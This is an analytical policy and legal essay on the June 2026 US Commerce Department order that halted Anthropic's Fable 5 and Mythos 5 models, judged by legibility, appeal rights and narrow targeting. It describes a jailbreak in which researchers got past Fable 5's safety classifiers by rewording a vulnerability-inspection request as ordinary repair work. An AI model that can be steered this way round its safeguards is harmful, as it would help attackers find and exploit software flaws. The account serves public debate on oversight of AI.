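# Legibility, appeal rights and narrow targeting in government intervention against frontier AI developers

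## The June 2026 shutdown of two AI models, and three criteria for judging it

On Friday, 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that immediately required it to get a government licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

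This was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). If "intervention" means any government order or pressure that stops, delays or restricts the development, release or use of a model, there was another that month. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

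Few of those involved deny that a government should sometimes be able to stop a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a power in an essay two days before the letter arrived. The company and the government disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was. Many outside critics, including some with no wish to defend Anthropic, objected to how the government reached and imposed its decision.

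### The models and the law behind the letter

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. On 9 June, Anthropic released one such model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public form, with heavy restrictions on anything to do with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted partners use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic released two forms because of what an earlier Mythos model could do in April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how that model could find unknown security flaws and combine them into working attacks on its own.

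Users can run their own copy of a model or use one hosted by a company. Anyone with enough computing power and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, can run a copy, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic keeps its weights on its own servers and sells hosted access, so customers send requests to those servers and receive only the model's answers. A company can end hosted access worldwide in an evening, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Lawyers dispute whether export law covers hosted access.

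A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. These safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviours.

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, and only the legislature can amend or repeal it. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and a later president can cancel it without the legislature's approval. Donald Trump cancelled his predecessor's 2023 order on AI in the first week of his second term, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. An agency is a government body that carries out statutes. Its orders require statutory authority, which is power that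 the legislature has given it. Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a government decision was lawful and adequately reasoned.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, acted through an "is informed" letter. Such a letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. BIS had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under export law's "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Because of that rule, the measure also affected engineers in Anthropic's own offices.

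### From Amazon's report to the restored access

Relations were already strained before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to receive Mythos. The company then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan relay. The White House says it first threatened export controls at that point. A source close to Anthropic told the news site Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the company cut the firm off without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

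The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a supplier of its computing power. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials that he had arranged for another purpose. They urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other companies', but the order that followed named only Anthropic's.

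Accounts of Friday's events differ by source. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. By then, at least five other companies had also called senior officials with concerns. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call in which the government cited a "national security threat", gave no details, and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei and his colleagues argued that the bypass was minor. The letter came at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

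*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, and other summaries wrongly describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter's licence requirement. In the Axios chronology, the deadline was set in the telephone call and expired almost three hours before the letter arrived. The letter took effect immediately. The 90-minute figure comes from people close to Anthropic. It does not contradict the official's account of hours of talks, because a morning of persuasion could well have ended in an ultimatum.

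Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. In it, he threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to a Bloomberg report based on a copy (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He invoked the emerging technologies provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

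Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington over the weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also attended. By Tuesday the talks were at an impasse. The first relief came on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also exempted those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. In passages quoted in Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place.

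The third letter, of 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to in return:

- to detect and address security risks in the models proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to tell the government about any malicious activity.

He also reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to the Reuters report in techpartner.news, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The restriction ended, but the government could now use the threat of reimposing it to enforce promises about models that did not yet exist.

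The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 June to their withdrawal on 30 June, and the public went without Fable 5 for about 19. Sources give one figure or the other for the length of the shutdown because they count to different dates. Spencer Fane uses 18 days, as does Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, though Rasser also puts the return of public access on 30 June, a day earlier than Anthropic does. Counting to 1 July gives 19 days, the figure in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also gives 19 days but ends the count on 30 June, which is correct only if the first and last days are both included.

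### Two accounts of the same bypass

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. In his account, as summarised in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the administration asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" issued the control. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass to a cyberweapon was clearly serious.

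Unnamed officials supplied the rest of the government's case. One accused the company of "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The same report contains the government's strongest technical claim, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Another official told Axios that the administration did not consider competing models comparable threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. A White House official said the administration's "hands were tied."

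Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, the company called the jailbreak narrow and said that a demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Its more detailed account of 30 June acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration.

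Anthropic explained that it had tuned its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. When a user gets past the classifiers, the request is therefore usually one of those in the margin, and Anthropic says this was true of Amazon's finding.

An outside reviewer, Katie Moussouris, agreed after reading Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Moussouris founded the firm Luta Security and is a former government adviser on cybersecurity. According to Kahn's (2026) account of her findings in *'Fix this code'*, the researchers had given Fable 5 code with known weaknesses. The model blocked a request to inspect the code for security problems but complied when the researchers worded the task as ordinary repair work. The model must find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could learn from the result. Moussouris argued that defenders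 need this service and that any attempt to block it would weaken the model for them. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws but not uniquely good.

The published evidence about what Amazon's demonstration produced favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or from a reviewer the company chose. The closest thing to a government finding is Anthropic's report that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is the US body that evaluates frontier models, and it has no power to restrict them.

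The comparison with weaker models also answers only part of Sacks's argument. It shows that this particular output was not dangerous, but the government was worried about what else the safeguards were blocking, and someone more skilled might have taken the same method further. Anthropic replies that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and its own teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that such a jailbreak is hard to find, though Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find one.

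Later events gave each side some support. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. A repair was therefore possible within three weeks, which is roughly what officials say they had asked for. Moussouris had been too pessimistic about that, but she was right about the drawback. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, which then go to the less capable Opus 4.8.

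The second dispute is about conduct. Officials say Anthropic brushed them off, and one told FOX Business that the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both sides agree that Anthropic played down the finding on Friday and kept the models running until the letter came. They disagree about what the government offered. Sacks says Amodei could choose to fix the models or withdraw them. The company says that on the first call the government only demanded withdrawal and described no fault that could have been fixed.

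Accounts also differ on whether the government had cleared the release. A source close to the company first told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government "did not object". Two days later, Anthropic's position was that it had received explicit approval. Officials say they had told the company that Fable 5 would be the first test of Trump's 2 June executive order on voluntary testing before release, and that Anthropic did not honour it. None of these reports cites a document showing whether the government approved the release or merely did not object.

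Some observers suspected a motive outside the technical dispute, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and the company was fighting that designation in court. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial harder to believe by publicly celebrating the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rasser thinks the question of motive can stay open, because even a sound technical case needed a structured process rather than one company's word against another's.

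### What the government did not disclose

The department never officially published the letter of 12 June, but reporters saw copies. Bloomberg found no explanation in it of why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters found that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both accounts could be right if Lutnick named a kind of danger but gave no facts connecting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to it. Anthropic's complaint that the letter lacked "specific details" supports this reading. The company says the government gave it only verbal evidence that night.

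As of July, the government had still not disclosed a specific threat, according to the Atlantic Council. Rasser adds that the technical details of Amazon's claims remained unclear, as did whether any third party had validated them. Anthropic and its competitors had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts.

Meanwhile, officials were giving reporters several reasons for the order, and each implied a different way to end it. If the problem was the bypass, fixing it would be enough. But in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official quoted on the first evening wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which no work on Fable's safeguards could speed up. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti,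 2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. That would call for stricter control of customers, yet an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised the subject in its conversations about the jailbreak. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if nobody could make the models proof against jailbreaks, the solution might simply be "an attitude fix".

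The government's reasons for lifting the restrictions were no clearer than its reasons for imposing them. Lutnick's public post on the withdrawal referred to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. FOX Business noted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes had altered that evaluation. The new classifier is the obvious candidate, but the commitments on future models may have mattered as much. BIS explains many of its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it negotiated this settlement in private, so another developer in the same position could learn little from it.

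The department has answered such complaints by citing its speed. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, said on 26 June that officials had needed only two weeks to protect security while keeping the United States ahead in AI. He has a fair point about the duration. A fuller procedure might have taken longer, and an official who believes a hacking tool is in circulation has reason to act before writing a long explanation.

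### Legibility, appeal rights and narrow targeting

Critics of the June order wanted different things. Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Atlantic Council asked for public criteria, a notice period and a procedure for appealing or narrowing an order. Rasser wants a new agency with more power than the government has now, subject to written findings, time limits, proportionate remedies and court review. Axios, in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, said the open questions were who should decide, on what evidence, and how the public would know the decision was justified. Most of these concerns fall under three criteria: legibility, appeal rights and narrow targeting.

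Legibility is the degree to which those affected by an order can know in advance what would trigger it, and learn afterwards what the government decided and why.

Appeal rights, also called recourse, are the rights to receive notice, to respond to the evidence, and to appeal the order to someone who did not make it and can change it. Talks with the official who signed the order do not count as recourse.

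Narrow targeting means limiting an order to the model, capability, users and period involved in the danger. An order can be narrow in one respect and very broad in another.

The three criteria are separate, but they are easy to confuse because an arbitrary order often fails all of them. To see the difference, suppose an agency learns that a model called Heron can help intruders break into hospital networks, and it orders the developer to act.

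In one version, the agency published a rule a year earlier that any model scoring above 60 on a named hacking test must leave the market. Heron scores 71, and the order cites the rule and the score. The order is legible, because anybody can see what happened and why. But it isn't narrowly targeted, because it takes Heron away from every user and for every purpose, including translation, with no end date. There is also no right of appeal, because no court or panel may hear a complaint.

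In a variant of this case, there is a tribunal but no published rule, and the agency relies on a test it has never described. The developer gets notice, sees the evidence in a closed room, and answers it before three judges who can cancel the order. They uphold it in one line, without reasons. The developer had recourse and used it, but other developers still cannot tell where the limit lies, hospitals that relied on Heron do not know why they lost it, and the ban is as wide as before.

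Or the agency orders that, for 30 days, Heron must not answer requests to probe hospital networks unless the user is a verified security worker. Hardly anyone else notices. But the agency had no rule beforehand and gives no reasons for the order, and only the official who signed it will hear objections. If that official has misread the evidence, the mistake will stand for the full 30 days, and nobody outside the agency will learn of it.

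The 12 June order did poorly on legibility. Anthropic could tell which models and people it covered, but not what finding had triggered it or what would end it. On recourse, the company spent the 18 days the order was in force bargaining with the department that had issued it. The first court challenge came on 23 June from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, and the controls ended a week later.

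The order was narrow in the products it targeted but broad in the users and uses it covered. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the department's actions targeted and company-specific, and they did apply to only two models from one developer, leaving Anthropic's other products untouched. But the order covered every foreign person in the world, including those in allied countries, and every task, and it had no expiry date. It also covered the foreign engineers at Anthropic whose help a repair might have needed. The letter of 26 June, which included an annex of approved institutions and exempted Anthropic's staff, came from the same department under the same export rules, so the department had chosen at least some of the original order's breadth.

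## Why governments without a dedicated power use ill-fitting ones

Many critics blame the breadth of the June order on a gap in the law more than on the officials who issued it. Rasser writes that an agency without substantive legal authority leaves the government "reaching for ill-fitting emergency tools". Within days of the shutdown, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* similarly argued that the Commerce Department may have no option except private, one-off directives unless the government considers wider safety rules for AI.

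The argument has four steps:

1. Officials who believe that a model poses an acute danger will act against it.
2. No US statute lets an agency restrict a model because the model is dangerous.
3. The officials therefore borrow a power that Congress granted for another purpose.
4. The borrowed power comes with its own trigger (the finding that permits its use), target (the people or transactions it covers) and remedy (what officials may order), so its effects miss the danger.

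The argument would explain a clumsy order even from an official who acted in good faith and cared only about security. It also implies that Congress could get narrower orders by creating a power designed for the job. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls the "blunt tool" of the episode. Strictly, a blunt tool is a legal power whose only available effects are much wider than the danger it is used against. Export controls may not meet that definition, because the department used the same power more narrowly two weeks later.

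### Powers that Congress granted for other purposes

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for Law & AI surveyed US law for powers that could be used to track and license frontier models and the hardware behind them. They concluded that existing law could not support a complete tracking and licensing system, but that more than a dozen powers could support parts of one. They rated the export regulations as likely to see further use. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites the survey as a rare early warning and says that the possibility had not shaped AI developers' decisions.

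The main candidates differ in what sets them off and what they allow.

| Power | Trigger | Target | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, through an "is informed" letter | An unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries | Exports, and releases of technology to foreign persons | A licence requirement |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A declared national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat, mainly from abroad | Property and transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest | Blocking, prohibiting or regulating them |
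| Defense Production Act | The needs of national defence, broadly defined | US industry | Priority contracts, allocation of resources, subsidies, compulsory reports |
| Procurement exclusion | A finding that a supplier endangers government systems | The supplier's work on covered contracts | Exclusion from those contracts |
| Informal pressure | None in law | Any company that officials can reach | Whatever the company agrees to |

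The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Act's information-gathering power to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. Opponents objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues consider this a dubious argument against a reporting duty, though they note that the Commerce Department had mostly used the power to survey particular industries. The objection is stronger against an order to withdraw a product. An agency could learn from a compulsory report that a model was dangerous, yet have no authority under the reporting power to stop it.

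IEEPA, the 1977 statute behind most US economic sanctions, does include a power to prohibit. But it requires a threat that originates mainly outside the United States, whereas Fable 5 came from an American company and the worry was what foreigners might do with it. The Treasury already uses IEEPA to stop certain cloud-based services to Russia, so restricting remote services is more familiar under IEEPA than under export law. However, one provision of the statute, the Berman Amendment, forbids controls on "informational materials", which may well include a model's written answers. The Treasury's sanctions office also has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that neither export law nor IEEPA squarely supported the June order, and that IEEPA was the weaker basis of the two.

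Procurement law controls only what the government buys, so excluding a supplier is nearly useless against a dangerous model already on sale to the public. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk followed the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and did not concern a dangerous capability. Lawfare explains that the statute addresses threats from foreign adversaries to the government's information technology, not a contract dispute with a domestic company. Hegseth announced that defence contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, but Fortune (2026) reported that most legal experts said the statute did not support this. By Anthropic's account, the formal designation covered only work on defence contracts.

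Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing to an off switch in the 2024 survey. It lets the president seize or shut down electronic devices, possibly including servers, in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues thought its use unlikely. It would also be a poor fit, since a server running the targeted model may also run many other programs and serve many other customers.

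Officials usually try persuasion before any of these. A White House official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* said the June order was "a last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Persuasion was enough with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The company gave the government a preview, shared its list of partners and called the limited release a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a repeatable process.

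Trump's executive order of 2 June made government testing before release voluntary and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The law firm HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the testing can be after what happened to Anthropic. At a House hearing in July, reported by S&P Global (2026), a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that developers by then knew of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if they did not follow the order's voluntary route.

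Unlike the other powers, informal pressure can be closely matched to the danger. Officials can limit a request to one model, a group of users and a few weeks. But this produces no order that a complying company could challenge and no rule that its competitors could read.

### How a rule about nationality shut the models down for everyone

Lutnick based the letter of 12 June on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation numbered section 744.22, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

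The second provision does not match what he ordered. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence on that basis for every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose. Previous "is informed" letters had usually dealt with particular customers. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, four members of Congress from both parties questioned the other provision. They asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip them. Kessler later told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one, although the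 State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications.

In a passage quoted by News Times, Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This requirement applied two tests to every request that reached Anthropic's servers, one for where the user was and one for who the user was.

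A company can estimate a user's location from an internet address, though the user can disguise it with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another place. Nationality is harder to determine. The export regulations count individuals as foreign if they are neither US citizens nor lawful residents, and companies as foreign if they are incorporated abroad. AI services had no reason to collect that information. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, points out that customers opened accounts with an email address and a registration form, and that no location filter can exclude a foreign-born engineer in a San Francisco office.

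Checking account holders' passports would not have solved the problem either, because many customers are businesses that have built a model into their own tools. Their employees, contractors and automated agents send it requests without dealing with Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such indirect use by foreign staff could also count as an export. An American business with a verified American owner could therefore still have put Anthropic in breach. With criminal penalties possible and no grace period, Anthropic could be sure of complying only by suspending access for everyone.

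The order's effects were both too broad and too narrow for the danger. The shutdown cut off the UK AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). By its terms, the order did not restrict an American in the United States who wanted to break into a hospital's network. R Street argues that it also did not stop an American from passing a model's answers to a foreigner. Those gaps closed only because the company decided to switch everything off.

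Reddie says a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a newsletter essay opposed to both the order and the company's policy ideas, suggests that the government may have wanted a total shutdown. Neither offers proof. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy while the controls were in force to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality data. If Anthropic could have built such checks in a few weeks, some of the harm to American users came from the immediate start date rather than from the nationality rule itself, though users from allied countries would have lost access either way.

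### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order also depended on an unsettled reading of the word "export". The item exported could be the model's weights, the answers it produces, or access to the running model, and each reading would justify a different order.

Rozenshtein considers the weights the cleanest fit, because they are the technology itself. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule put some models' weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and did not enforce it. Even a valid control on weights would have done little here, because Anthropic's weights stay on its servers. The control would have applied to foreign employees who handle the weights, but to hardly any customers.

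Controlling the models' answers would come closer to addressing what officials feared. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If certain hacking tools are controlled, an answer explaining how to build one might be controlled technology too, a reading Rozenshtein thinks is arguable. But Lutnick's letter applied to the models, and Mayer Brown notes that he did not identify any controlled item they were necessary for. A theory based on dangerous answers also gives no obvious reason to block harmless ones, such as a translation. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

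The remaining basis is access, but the department's own past positions weigh against it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still posted on the bureau's website. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that merely theoretical or potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. A Fable user types a request and receives a reply without ever seeing the weights, architecture or code.

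The government's best answer is that use of a model is a kind of transfer, because enough use can reproduce the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which machines run. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should count for a hosted model when it does not count for a program.

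In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown says the bill reflects a judgement that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is reasonable evidence of that, but legislators sometimes act only to remove doubt about existing law, and a bill that has passed one chamber does not change the existing statute.

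Some export lawyers found the order less strange. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible software and technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian product with military uses that they exist to govern. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. They have a good point that models can fall under export law, but it does not explain how answering a question transfers the model.

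### The Legion lawsuit and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling

A court nearly had to decide the matter. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Part of its development team is Canadian and works from Canada. Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would keep any advantage they gained while it went without the model. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reported that Legion asked the judge to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement.

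According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion based its case on a contractual right to use Fable 5. It alleged that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. It also relied on the Berman Amendment and the major questions doctrine. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, gave a broader reason for suing in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*: "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another company".

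No judge ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the controls. Anthropic had stayed out of the case and thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. HSF Kramer advises other companies that cooperation may get faster and better results than litigation. That may be sound advice for each company, but if they all follow it, no court will test the department's reading of "export", and the department will still be able to use it.

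The major questions doctrine is a rule of interpretation that applies when an agency or the president claims a power of vast economic and political significance. Judges look for clear authorisation from Congress and do not accept broad or ambiguous wording. The doctrine became newly relevant to export orders on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs on nearly all US trading partners, relying on the statute's power to "regulate" the "importation" of goods. The Court held, by six votes to three, that those words do not authorise tariffs.

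The six justices in the majority gave different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied the doctrine, stressing that no president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in half a century. They rejected any exception for emergency statutes and did not think the doctrine was inapplicable because tariffs involve foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute and thought the doctrine unnecessary. The three dissenters would not apply it in foreign affairs.

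The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), expects challengers to use the ruling against export restrictions and advises them to show that the government has never claimed the power before. Two facts would help them show this about the June order. Mayer Brown describes treating access to a model as an export as novel for BIS, and the bureau had told companies for years that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

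The comparison with tariffs is limited, however. The government conceded that the president has no peacetime tariff power of his own, and an analysis in Lawfare treats that concession as the basis of the case. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, whereas the Export Control Reform Act plainly grants power over exports. Congress also passed the Act in 2018 with new technologies in mind, so it does not fit one of the several warning signs listed in *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, an old statute suddenly put to a new use.

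The Yale Journal on Regulation reads the ruling as limiting the doctrine to powers that are both unheralded and transformative. The government could argue that an 18-day restriction on two products is not transformative. A challenger would answer that the claimed power has no such limits, because the same reading of "export" would let BIS decide which foreigners may use any controlled software hosted in the United States.

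Only three justices relied on the doctrine in February, so a challenger with no other argument could not count on a majority. The simpler argument, that answering a prompt does not "release" a model, could appeal to justices on both sides of the debate over the doctrine. A general licensing system built on existing law would be much more vulnerable to challenge than a single letter. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concluded nine months before the June order that the doctrine would require new legislation before agencies could approve or refuse model releases.

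### How well the argument holds up

The June events are good evidence that officials will act without a dedicated power. The administration had promised to keep regulation away from AI, and it imposed the order ten days after disclaiming any licensing of models. If a government with those views used an emergency power, others probably would too.

Belief in a danger may not fully explain the order, though. R Street objects that the department did not restrict any of the other public models on which the same bypass worked. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell how much the company's poor relations with Washington contributed. A new statute would help less if the real cause was hostility to one developer.

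The claim that no US statute makes a model's danger the legal test for intervention is also sound. Mark and Scher allow that emergency powers might cover dangerous AI in a true emergency. But a judge would then decide whether the president had properly declared an emergency and whether a foreign interest was involved, and could uphold or strike down an order under those powers without considering what the model could do.

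The last step of the argument is much weaker, because the letter of 26 June showed that the same law allowed narrower terms. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, so limiting the first letter to those countries would have made it both narrower and easier to defend. Lutnick could also have given an end date instead of writing "until further notice". Mayer Brown mentions that BIS could have used 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, to publish the technical features that concerned it and apply them to every developer. This evidence suggests that officials chose broad terms that export law did not require.

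They had some reason to make the order broad. A letter limited to China and Russia would have been easy to evade with a virtual private network, and listing trusted institutions takes time. Loveless sets out the case that the cautious course is to suspend transfers quickly and broadly, then judge the technical merits. This is a fair defence of a broad order issued on a Friday evening, but it weakens with each day the order stays unchanged.

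Export law also gave the department no direct way to order a repair. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix a safeguard that protects against misuse by Americans as much as by foreigners, but they could only require a licence and then offer to lift the requirement if the company fixed the safeguard and made other promises. They eventually got a more precise result, but through private bargaining under a worldwide ban. The missing power therefore seems to have made a broad order the easiest first move, though not an unavoidable one. A statute that let an agency order a repair, or a limit on one capability, would remove that excuse for a broad order.

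Officials might not choose the new statute. An "is informed" letter is quick and confidential, and it needs no interagency review. Unless Congress also made the new procedure the only way to restrict a model, an official who wanted speed or secrecy could keep using these letters.

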